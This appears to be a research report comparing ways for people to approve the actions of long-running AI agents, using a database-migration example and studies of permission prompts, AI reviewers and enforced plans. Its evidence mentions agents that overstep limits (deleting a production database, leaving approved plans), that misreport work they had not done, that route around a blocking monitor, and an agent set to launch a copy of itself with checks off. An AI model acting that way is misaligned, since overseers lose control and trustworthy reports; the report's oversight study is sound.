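# Plan-level approval, batched checkpoints and asynchronous sign-off for long-running AI agents

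## What does it mean to take human approval off the critical path?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, or steps. At each step it does something such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, then uses the result to choose the next step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts autonomously towards a user's goals by using tools, which excludes programs that only auto-complete code. Small jobs take a handful of steps, while large ones take hundreds over a period of hours, and a few of those steps can do serious damage, such as deleting a table or emailing every customer.

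The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the dangerous steps. This is technically simple because the model acts on the outside world only through the software around it, called the harness. In a loop, the harness gives the model the current state of the task, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers insert intervention points into this loop, where a person can inspect a proposed action and approve, reject or correct it. In the simplest version, the harness holds the action and does nothing else until the person answers.

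In project planning, a task's critical path is the chain of events that determines when it finishes. Any delay on that path delays the whole task, while a delay elsewhere matters only if it grows long enough to hold up the path. A person's answer is on the critical path whenever the agent cannot take its next step without it, so the task stops while the person is away. Taking approval off the critical path means arranging the work so that a person still decides, but the agent's progress depends much less on how quickly each decision comes.

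Letting a person decide has a deference cost with three parts: the agent's waiting, the person's attention, and rework, which is work the agent must redo because a correction came late. Reducing one part tends to increase another. An agent that stops before every risky step waits a great deal but rarely builds on something the person would have refused, while an agent that never stops loses no time to waiting but may have hours of work to redo. People who approve one prompt after another also stop looking closely, a pattern that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as "approval fatigue".

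Human approval is supposed to protect corrigibility, which is an AI system's disposition to let people correct, redirect or stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), which announced the report that introduced the notion, calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent has default incentives to resist shutdown or a change to its preferences. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent failures, adds that the people correcting the system must have the authority to do so, because an agent that obeys anyone is submissive, which is a different and more dangerous property.

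Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, and it only has an effect when someone corrects the agent. If an agent deletes a database at step 580 and a human objects at step 590, the agent may stop at once, but the database is still gone. An approval design can therefore change how much a correction achieves without changing the agent's willingness to accept it.

### One task, five ways to supervise it

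Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records to a new database. The job takes 600 steps and four hours, not counting time spent waiting for people. Most of the steps are harmless, such as reading tables, writing conversion scripts, counting rows and running tests. Forty are risky enough to need permission. Some of these change who can read the live records, one merges customer records that look like duplicates, another points the company's website at the new database, and one near the end deletes the old database.

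Suppose also that the agent mistakenly treats any two customers with the same email address as one person, so it merges couples who share an address into a single record.

Under per-action approval, the agent stops before each of the forty risky steps and waits for a person to allow it. The merge is one of those forty requests, and it arrives before any record has changed. A person who notices the faulty rule can refuse the merge and prevent any damage. This is the most cautious of the usual arrangements and one reference point for what follows.

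The other reference point is review only at the end, where a person examines the migration after the agent has finished it. By then, the website has been running on the merged records and the old database no longer exists. An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense, and deleting the database without a backup was not reversible. The reviewer may find the mistake but have no good way to repair it.

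Three designs lie between these two.

With plan-level approval, the agent first writes out what it intends to do: copy these tables, remove duplicate customers, test, switch the website over, and delete the old database. A person reads the plan, may change it, and approves it once. The agent then carries out all forty risky steps without asking again. The faulty merge is in the plan, but it may appear only as "remove duplicate customers", with no mention of email addresses. The approval also covers only what the plan describes, and unless separate software enforces the plan, the person is relying on the agent to follow it.

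With batched checkpoints, the agent stops at milestones, and at each stop a person reviews all the work since the last one. The number of steps between two stops is the review interval. Here the company might put one checkpoint after the copying and merging and another just before the switch. The reviewer sees results instead of proposals, which can help because a customer count that has dropped by several thousand is easier to notice than a questionable line in a script. The merge has already happened by then, but the old database is still there, so the agent can correct the rule and redo whatever came after it.

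With asynchronous sign-off, the agent sends its request and keeps working while it waits for an answer. It can set the merge aside and do something that does not depend on it, such as converting the product catalogue. Or it can carry out the merge provisionally, on a copy, and build on the result. The timing of the answer then matters because of the commit point, the moment when provisional work takes effect in the outside world, which in the example is the website switch. If the merge is refused before the switch, the company has to discard some work, but after the switch customers are already using the records.

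These arrangements differ in what the person approves (an action, a plan, or a stretch of work), whether the person decides before or after the work, and whether the agent waits for the decision.

| Arrangement | What the person approves | When | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | One risky action | Before the action | Yes, at every risky step |
| Plan-level approval | A plan for the whole task | Before the work | Yes, once, at the start |
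| Batched checkpoint | All work since the last stop | After that work, before the next stretch | Yes, at each checkpoint |
| Asynchronous sign-off | An action or a piece of work | Before the action, or after provisional work | No, unless it runs out of other work or reaches a commit point |
| Review only at the end | The finished result | After everything | No |

As the last column shows, only asynchronous sign-off takes human approval strictly "off the critical path", and only while the agent has other work to do. Plan-level approval combines the waiting into one pause before the first step, and batched checkpoints reduce forty pauses to a few. The designs can be combined. The company could approve a plan, add a checkpoint before the switch, and still require separate approval for the deletion. It could also use an AI reviewer between the human decisions, with a separate model allowing or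 blocking the agent's actions in place of a person.

Other classifications tend to merge the third question with the second. Zhou and colleagues list three common patterns: approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation triggers, under which the agent runs freely until a risk signal makes it halt and ask. In their version of review after execution, a person inspects results before the agent commits them or continues. Committing and continuing differ greatly in their effect on speed, because an agent that needs approval only to commit can keep working while it waits. The familiar terms human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop have much the same problem, and none of them fits one-time approval of a plan very well. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, a person on the loop watches and intervenes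 in exceptional cases, and an agent with the person out of the loop acts alone with occasional guidance.

In practice, people mix methods of oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work, and found at least four kinds: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing its output. The interviews show that a good deal of supervision happens before the agent has done anything, but the sample is small and made up of heavy users, so it can't show how common each habit is.

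### Consent and exception

Whether a subordinate should wait for approval is an old question in management that engineers later took up. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a 1999 study of air traffic control by Dekker and Woods, traces "management by exception" back to industrial writers such as Henry Towne in 1886 and Frederick Taylor in 1911. Taylor wanted managers to receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked anything unusually good or bad. In the mid-1970s the idea passed into supervisory control, the study of people who oversee an automated process from a distance instead of operating it by hand. In this version, computers picked out the exceptions instead of an assistant.

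The engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, has ten levels, from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its supervisor. Levels five and six matter most here. At level five the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, while at level six it goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

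Cockpit automation can be managed by consent or by exception. Under management by consent, the automation waits until the pilot explicitly agrees. The Airbus A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the pilot stops it. A modern flight management system can fly an entire programmed route this way.

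*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high, or the task was not critical. The survey recorded stated preferences and did not measure which method catches more errors. Someone supervising a four-hour migration alongside a day's other work might prefer management by exception because of the time pressure and workload, but deleting the customer database is a critical task.

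Management by exception is also harder for the supervisor than it seems. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report which found that supervisors in newly automated steel plants could see little of what the process was doing and did not know how intervening would interfere with the machine's self-correction. As a result, they often let problems escalate. More generally, a supervisor who waits for more evidence judges the situation better but acts later, when stepping in may have become harder or impossible. An agent's supervisor faces the same choice between waiting and intervening when a request is open and a migration is half finished.

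Designs for AI agents include both management by consent and management by exception. Per-action approval and plan-level approval are both forms of consent, but differ in how much one approval covers. At a batched checkpoint, the agent asks for consent to continue. Asynchronous sign-off can be either, depending on what the agent does if it reaches the commit point before anyone has replied. If it holds the work there, the company still manages by consent, and the agent avoids most of the waiting. If it goes ahead, the company has moved to management by exception, regardless of how the approval button is labelled.

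### How common human approval is now

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material. They found runtime approval, in which a user allows or rejects operations while the agent is running, in 15 of the 21. Of the five kinds of human involvement they distinguish, only this one pauses the agent. The user usually approves a single command or call, so alternatives to per-action approval are still unusual.

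The count covers products that offer approval, not sessions in which somebody approves an action. Several of the products let users permanently allow a type of action or skip the prompts altogether. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* uses a different measure and reports a lower figure, with human approval in 36 percent of the loops in a public collection written for coding agents. Those approvals are concentrated around actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect live systems.

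Of the products that Wang and colleagues examined, Devin, Cognition's software-engineering agent, departs most clearly from the norm. It has one checkpoint for the plan and a later one for the pull request, the bundle of code changes that a person reviews before it joins the main code. That amounts to plan-level approval followed by a review of finished work, but according to Cognition's documentation, Devin by default waits only thirty seconds for feedback on its plan before proceeding. A user who is watching can object or ask for changes. If the user is away, the plan goes ahead without a response, which is Sheridan's level six.

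## What does approving every action cost, and what does it catch?

The main drawback of per-action approval is waiting, as the database migration shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has 240 minutes of work to do, and that its supervisor is busy with something else, takes 6 minutes to notice each request, and needs half a minute to read and answer a request about a single action. Forty requests at 6.5 minutes each add 260 minutes, so a four-hour job takes eight hours and twenty minutes.

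If the person approves a plan instead, the agent waits 21 minutes, 6 for the person to notice the plan and 15 for them to read it. Four batched checkpoints add 44 minutes, because the person takes 6 minutes to notice each one and 5 to read it.

With asynchronous sign-off on the same four pieces of work, the agent keeps working during the 11 minutes it waits for each answer. Suppose the person rejects 10 percent of requests, and each rejection means the agent must discard what it did in those 11 minutes. The expected loss is 1.1 minutes per request, or about 4 minutes for the whole job. Even if the person rejected all four, the agent would lose 44 minutes, the same time it would have spent waiting at the checkpoints.

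| Arrangement | Decisions | Minutes added | Total minutes | Minutes of the person's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 40 | 260 | 500 | 20 |
| Plan-level approval | 1 | 21 | 261 | 15 |
| Four batched checkpoints | 4 | 44 | 284 | 20 |
| Asynchronous sign-off on the same four | 4 | about 4 | about 244 | 20 |

Review only at the end adds nothing to the 240 minutes, because the reading comes after the agent has finished.

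The designs in each row require about the same amount of the person's attention. Per-action approval adds 260 minutes, of which 240 are spent waiting for somebody to notice a request and only 20 reading, so the other designs mostly save waiting time. How much they save depends on how fast people respond. With a 30-minute delay per request, per-action approval would add more than twenty hours, and the four checkpoints a little over two. With no delay, per-action approval would add only 20 minutes, about as much as a plan or the four checkpoints. But someone would have to watch the agent for the whole job to answer that fast, so reducing the agent's wait would take up more of the person's time.

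The assumed rate of 40 requests in 600 steps is close to what OpenAI found with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 720 reached outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may act freely, and each would have interrupted a user under manual approval. Half a minute per request is probably too long. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people allowed or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant and spent about 8 seconds on each. The 6-minute delay is a guess and can be far too short. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by the AI company Anthropic, describes an engineer who starts an agent at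 10 p.m. and finds three finished pieces of work in the morning. An AI reviewer was checking that agent's actions. If the agent had needed a person's permission, it could have waited at its first request all night.

The table omits the mistakes that the person misses and almost all of the time spent redoing faulty work, which depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. It also counts every minute of attention equally, although forty half-minute interruptions probably disrupt a person's work more than one 15-minute reading, because the person has to find their place again forty times. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts. Someone supervising four such migrations at once, with forty prompts each, would get 160.

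### Nearly every request gets a yes

Whether the waiting is worth it depends on what the person catches. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In August 2026 the company began switching the default on most of its plans from per-action approval to an AI reviewer, which it calls auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent.

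Anthropic reads the 97 percent as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the requests are probably safe. The second point weakens the first, because careful and careless people have almost the same approval rate when bad requests are rare. Someone who read all forty requests in the migration carefully and refused only the faulty merge would approve 39 of them, or 97.5 percent. OpenAI's AI reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in the snapshot. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

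To separate care from habit, someone has to put a request that is certainly bad in front of people and see what they do.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

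Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. People refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The AI reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89 percent), and its block rate did not change with session length.

The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the AI reviewer had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, just 6 more than the AI reviewer alone, so human approval added almost nothing as a second check in this study.

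The 13.6 percent figure may not hold for real work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at stake, so they had less reason to read the prompts than someone who could lose a customer database. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Fatigue might not explain all of the drop from 17 to 5 percent, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and may be over-represented among those who had already seen fifty. Anthropic was also studying its own product and used the result to justify a new default.

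Still, the gap is so wide that even a large correction would not close it. If real stakes tripled the human rate, people would catch about 41 percent of such commands and approve the other 59. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily accepted the finding about people because he regards confirmation fatigue as real. He pointed out that the AI reviewer would still have let 11 percent through, and wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

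Anthropic also studied real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting but brings a different problem. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm meant damage at least on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

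Users chose which mode to work in, which may skew the comparison. One of the engineers in Vorwerck uses auto mode for most things but switches to checking each step by hand for work on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they include more of the dangerous work. The comparison shows that manual approval lets real damage through, but it is weaker evidence that manual approval lets through more damage than an AI reviewer would on the same job.

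### When people do better

Yan found a much higher catch rate. The study, which had no company sponsor, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant followed the same script of 18 actions for everyone. Of these, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and let through 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

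The figure was 60 percent here and 14 percent in Anthropic's study partly because the prompts here were easier. Each described the action in plain language, with the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas a coding agent usually shows a command. There were also only 18 prompts, and more than a third were overreach, so refusing was a routine part of the task. The two studies also defined a mistake differently. Thirty of the 34 participants here allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which counted as overreach even though plenty of people would welcome it. Only 7 allowed the public post. Like Anthropic's testers, these participants had nothing real to lose.

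Together, these figures suggest that people can veto sensibly when requests are few and readable, though neither figure is a general catch rate for per-action approval. In long coding sessions, requests are usually neither few nor readable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request for permission to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports.

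Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the respondents, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who does read the requests called it exhausting, and another said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of working faster. And 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would help with the migration's final deletion, but it might help less with the merge, where the request looks like an ordinary clean-up script and the error is in one line.

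Even developers who review code carefully seem to approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67 percent among everyone else. It was higher among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70 percent, against 43 percent of the rest). That difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

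Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what the agent changed, less often approved destructive commands and access to sensitive files without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Approval prompts may also focus on the wrong problem. In the survey, developers most often said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a bad approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent said they step in because the agent is about to run a risky command, which is the main risk permission prompts are meant to catch.

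All of this evidence is self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. But people were tuning out warnings before AI agents existed. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's responses to permission warnings over three weeks and found that people heeded the warnings substantially less as time went on. The decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. This suggests designers can slow habituation, though doing so doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for approval.

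### Switching it off

The comparison so far has assumed that the person at least receives the request, but many users choose settings that prevent this. In Claude Code, they can write an allow-rule, which approves in advance every command matching a pattern, or start a session with all permission checks bypassed.

According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for system commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only a minority of these rules are narrow and sensible. Five percent of users allow any command. Another 43 percent allow anything that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do anything. Anthropic gets a figure of 62 percent of users when it counts people who had at some point used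 bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a system command. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in bypass mode.

In the migration, a Python rule of this kind could remove the most important approval requests without anyone deciding to. If the agent put the merge in a Python script, the rule would match and the script would run without a prompt. The same could happen with the deletion of the old database.

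Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise these numbers, but outside evidence points in the same direction. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Of these, 14.5 percent allowed any Python command, 22.2 percent allowed the command that permanently deletes files, and only 1.1 percent forbade anything. The Python figure is well below Anthropic's, but UpGuard counted files for single projects, published by January 2026, while Anthropic counted users, most of whom have several projects, five months later. Developers who publish their private settings may also not be typical.

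UpGuard also says the rules accumulate because Claude Code offers to stop asking about similar actions when a user keeps approving them. This is reasonable if the user has thought about the approvals, but if they were approving out of boredom, a few minutes of inattention create a rule that stays in the file until someone removes it.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and one settings file always allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself with its safety checks off. They argue that the friction of approval is itself a security risk, because it pushes people towards having no enforced limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent approve its own actions automatically. These reports can't show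 how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't file reports when it goes well.

Some people who turn off approval still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an Anthropic usage study, that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users do so more often, but according to Wu and colleagues, who cite records from millions of sessions, they also interrupt the agent more often. Some people seem to be moving from approving each action to stepping in only when something looks wrong. That can be a sound way to supervise if they are watching when it matters and can still reverse the action when they notice a problem.

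Asking people to write better rules in advance does not obviously help. A second group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve every action, yet felt just as much in control. This is a reason to be wary of approval designs supported mainly by evidence that users like them.

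### What there is to lose

A company that replaces per-action approval with a plan or a few checkpoints gives up thirty-odd chances to stop the agent before it acts. How much protection it loses depends on what the person would have done with those chances. Anthropic's study suggests that a tired developer clicking through a long session has perhaps a one in twenty chance of stopping a plainly dangerous command. Someone reading a short list of clear requests might stop more than half. A session that began in bypass mode loses no protection, because the agent was already acting without approval.

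Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action, handing the job to its AI reviewer is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Deleting the old customer database is that kind of change. It would make sense to keep a separate approval for it under any of the designs, and to state in the request what will be lost instead of just showing the command. Asking rarely is probably not enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session.

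It is harder to justify spending six minutes on each of the other thirty-nine requests. Any design that drops them should be compared with how people actually handle approvals late in a long session, including switching some of them off, because the company was rarely getting forty careful decisions.

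## What does approving a plan bind the agent to?

Plan-level approval replaces the database migration's forty requests with one document, so its value depends on what that document commits the agent to. In current products, the agent usually explores with read-only access before writing the plan, which the person can then approve, edit or send back. If the agent finds during the work that circumstances differ from the plan, a rule, often unwritten, determines what happens next.

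### Real versions of the procedure

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores by reading files and running commands, then writes a plan. The software blocks edits during this process. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and leave later actions to the AI reviewer, approve it but confirm each edit by hand, or tell the agent to keep planning. The user can also edit the plan directly in a text editor. Changes can still happen during planning. By default the AI reviewer decides which commands may run, so it could mistakenly allow one that makes a change, and the block on edits does not apply in sessions where the user has made bypass mode available.

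*Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the database company Snowflake, describes a version closer to the migration. Snowflake's agent can normally run commands that change a database's structure and contents as soon as it gets a task. In plan mode, it can only explore, search documentation and ask questions until the user approves a plan.

Research agents follow the same procedure, but with lower stakes. With Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a developer requests a research plan, corrects it over several turns, and approves it by turning off the planning setting. The agent then works in the background for several minutes. Because it mostly searches and reads, it is more likely to produce a disappointing report than to destroy anything if it departs from the plan.

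Approving a plan in Claude Code also switches the whole session to a new permission mode. If the user chooses auto mode, it applies to whatever the agent does next, whether or not the plan mentioned it. The AI reviewer still blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. By default, it also blocks other actions that Anthropic lists, including production migrations and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. That list would cover some of the riskiest work in the example, but it is based on how dangerous actions are, so an action that contradicts the plan may not be on it.

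### Advice, scope or program

An approved plan can bind an agent in three ways. It can be advice, which the agent may depart from. It can be a grant of scope, which fixes the files, accounts, money and time the agent may use. Or it can be a program that the surrounding software forces the agent to follow.

A coding agent's plan is mostly advice, because no software checks each action against it. Writing the plan as code doesn't by itself make it binding. In *ActionEngine*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate apps through their graphical interfaces, the agent writes its plan as a Python program and runs it block by block. When a block fails, another part of the system repairs the code or changes the plan without asking anyone.

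Users do complain about agents that stray from their plans or tasks. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find and sort 6,623 descriptions of failures. Departures from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5 percent, work outside the task 7.5 percent, and consequential actions taken without asking 4.2 percent. Sticking to a plan that no longer fit the circumstances made up only 0.5 percent, though people may find that harder to notice. These are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents depart from plans. The Reddit ranking also bore no relation to how many of 73 experienced users had met each kind of failure.

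When a person grants scope, they approve limits, such as a set of tables, one account and a maximum of six hours, and the agent decides how to work within them. Software can enforce many such limits without understanding the task. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, for example, the harness checks a proposed tool call against allow-rules and passes any call still undecided to a function supplied by the developer, which could ask a person.

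Wang and colleagues found scope settings in 16 of the 21 production systems they studied, one more than had runtime approval. Like the allow-rules that pile up in Claude Code, these scopes tend to widen and not narrow again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which the researchers trace to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task. A scope tied to one approved plan could at least expire when the plan ends.

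### ACE, a plan the agent cannot leave

Enforced plans come mainly from security research. An agent that chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or app output. If the software fixes the steps before the agent reads any of this material, the hidden instructions can't add steps.

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, built a system on this idea. Its name stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, after its three phases.

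In the abstract phase, a model receives only the user's request, without a list of the apps the user has installed. It defines the "abstract apps" it needs, giving each a name, a description and the types of its inputs and outputs, and writes a program that calls them. The program can include loops and conditions and is written in a restricted form of Python that other software can analyse. For a request to summarise a file, the plan calls one abstract app to load the file and another to summarise it, then displays the result.

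The concrete phase matches each abstract app to an installed one. ACE gives priority to combinations that need fewer privileges, and checks that private data cannot flow to an app that is not cleared to receive it. If no permitted combination exists, ACE stops with an error.

In the execution phase, ACE runs the program with each app in an isolated container. App outputs come back as data of a declared type, such as a number or a string, and ACE never puts them into a planning model's prompt. A malicious app can therefore return a wrong value, but its output can't make the system call another app.

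Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in app outputs, and no attacker's app ran. With the best pair of models, ACE completed 75.2 percent of the users' tasks. Most failures came from the matching phase, which missed the right installed app in about 18 percent of cases.

ACE is designed to protect a user's request from malicious apps, and nobody approves its abstract plan. The plan would still suit human approval well, because the system would run the same steps the person had read. But it would also run a mistaken plan exactly as written.

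This makes ACE less flexible. A coding agent explores before it plans, but ACE has to write its program before anything has read the database. It can't list the unused columns because it doesn't know which columns exist. At best, it can write a rule to check each column and drop it if no program reads it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the general difficulty of fixing a plan in advance when the data determines which steps are needed. It also describes an attack in which someone falsifies what the agent observes to steer it into a branch that the plan allows but the user would not want. In the migration, a false report that no program reads a column would make the agent drop a column that is still in use.

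*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) is stricter still. Its planner writes the whole plan at once, and an interpreter that cannot add, remove or reorder steps carries it out. Any failure ends the task. SPA rules out replanning because each revision would give an attacker another chance to influence the plan. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of agents under attack, SPA completed 53 percent of tasks without its data-flow checks and 29 percent with them. Both versions ran fixed plans, so the drop comes from the checks, which stop untrusted data from driving sensitive actions. In a migration, old data constantly determines new writes, which would trigger the same checks unless the company marked the old database as trusted.

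*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) says that designers have so far applied such plans only where the agent has a small set of tools with known side effects. A 600-step migration run from a command line doesn't fit that description. A company might instead have a person approve a plan in English and a model translate it into a form that software can enforce. If the translation is wrong, though, the software will enforce a plan that the person didn't approve. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a formal planning language kept the right meaning.

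### The column that was not unused

Suppose the approved migration plan contains the line "remove unused columns". During exploration, the agent found an old tax code column that the website never reads and listed it for removal. Halfway through the migration, it discovers that a monthly billing job still reads that column.

If the plan is advice, the agent can keep the column and tell someone, which is the sensible choice. It can also drop the column because the plan listed it, or rewrite the billing job to use a different field so that the column really is unused. The rewrite might be well meant, but it changes how the company bills its customers, and no one has agreed to that. The outcome depends on the agent's judgement, and the person who approved the plan may learn of it only from the final report.

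Now suppose the plan is a grant of scope that covers the customer database but not the billing code. The harness blocks the billing code rewrite but allows the column deletion, because the column is in the approved database. A grant of scope limits how far damage can spread, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within the approved area.

Under an enforced program, the outcome depends on how the planner wrote the step. If the program names the column, the interpreter drops it, even if an earlier step found that the billing job reads it. If the program first checks for readers and skips any column that has one, the column is kept, provided the check covers billing. If the program treats a reader as an error, the task may stop with the database half migrated.

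The best outcome is probably for the agent to leave the column alone, carry on with work that doesn't depend on it, and ask. An advisory plan allows this but doesn't require it, and the other two provide for it only if someone anticipated the case. The company also needs a rule for when its approval stops applying.

### When to ask again

Wang and colleagues argue that permissions fixed at the start can't be a complete solution, because new sub-goals appear during the work and the outside world changes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for systems of agents in which a plan "is not authorization to execute" until it comes with the required decisions about policy and authority. Changing the plan afterwards may require new decisions. Each plan also includes its own checkpoints and rules for handling failure, such as retrying once, then trying another provider, then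 going to a person.

Four events are reasonable triggers for renewed approval.

| Trigger | Example in the migration | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New resource | The agent tries to edit the billing job | The harness, by comparing the action with the approved scope |
| New irreversible action | The agent tries to drop a column the plan did not list, with no backup | The harness or an AI reviewer, if it recognises that the action is irreversible |
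| Failed assumption | An "unused" column has a reader | Usually the agent, or a check written into the plan |
| Overspent budget | The work passes its limit of six hours | A timer or counter outside the agent |

Budgets are the easiest to enforce, and ACE already ends any app that runs past a preset time. Irreversibility is harder, since the same command is reversible when a backup exists and irreversible when it doesn't. Failed assumptions are the hardest because the evidence may be visible only to the agent, which has to recognise that it matters and then choose to stop. In the Reddit data, 276 complaints were about agents that failed to ask and 81 were about agents that asked needlessly. Mittal and colleagues also found that 10.3 percent of the reported failures involved agents claiming to have done things they had not done, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its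 departures from the plan.

A separate model can look for departures from the plan instead. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an evaluator that reads the complete record of a run and notes each deviation from the plan it finds there. Because this happens after the run, it can't prevent the loss of a column. The evaluator also judges the agent against its revised plans, so an agent that rewrote its plan and followed the new version could score well. To check whether the agent kept to what was approved, the evaluator has to compare the run with the version the person approved.

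Once a trigger fires, refusing the action is often not enough. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service-style transactions in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For example, an agent that can't drop a database column may try to empty it. Pausing to ask a person at least reveals the underlying problem, though a company that makes its triggers too fine-grained will end up with per-action approval again.

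### Comparing results with expectations

One way to catch failed assumptions is to have the agent write down what it expects before it acts. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) tried this to reduce computing. Choosing several actions at once takes less computing than calling the model for each one, but the later actions may rest on assumptions that are no longer true. In one example, an agent fails to put a cup into a closed oven and then turns the oven on anyway.

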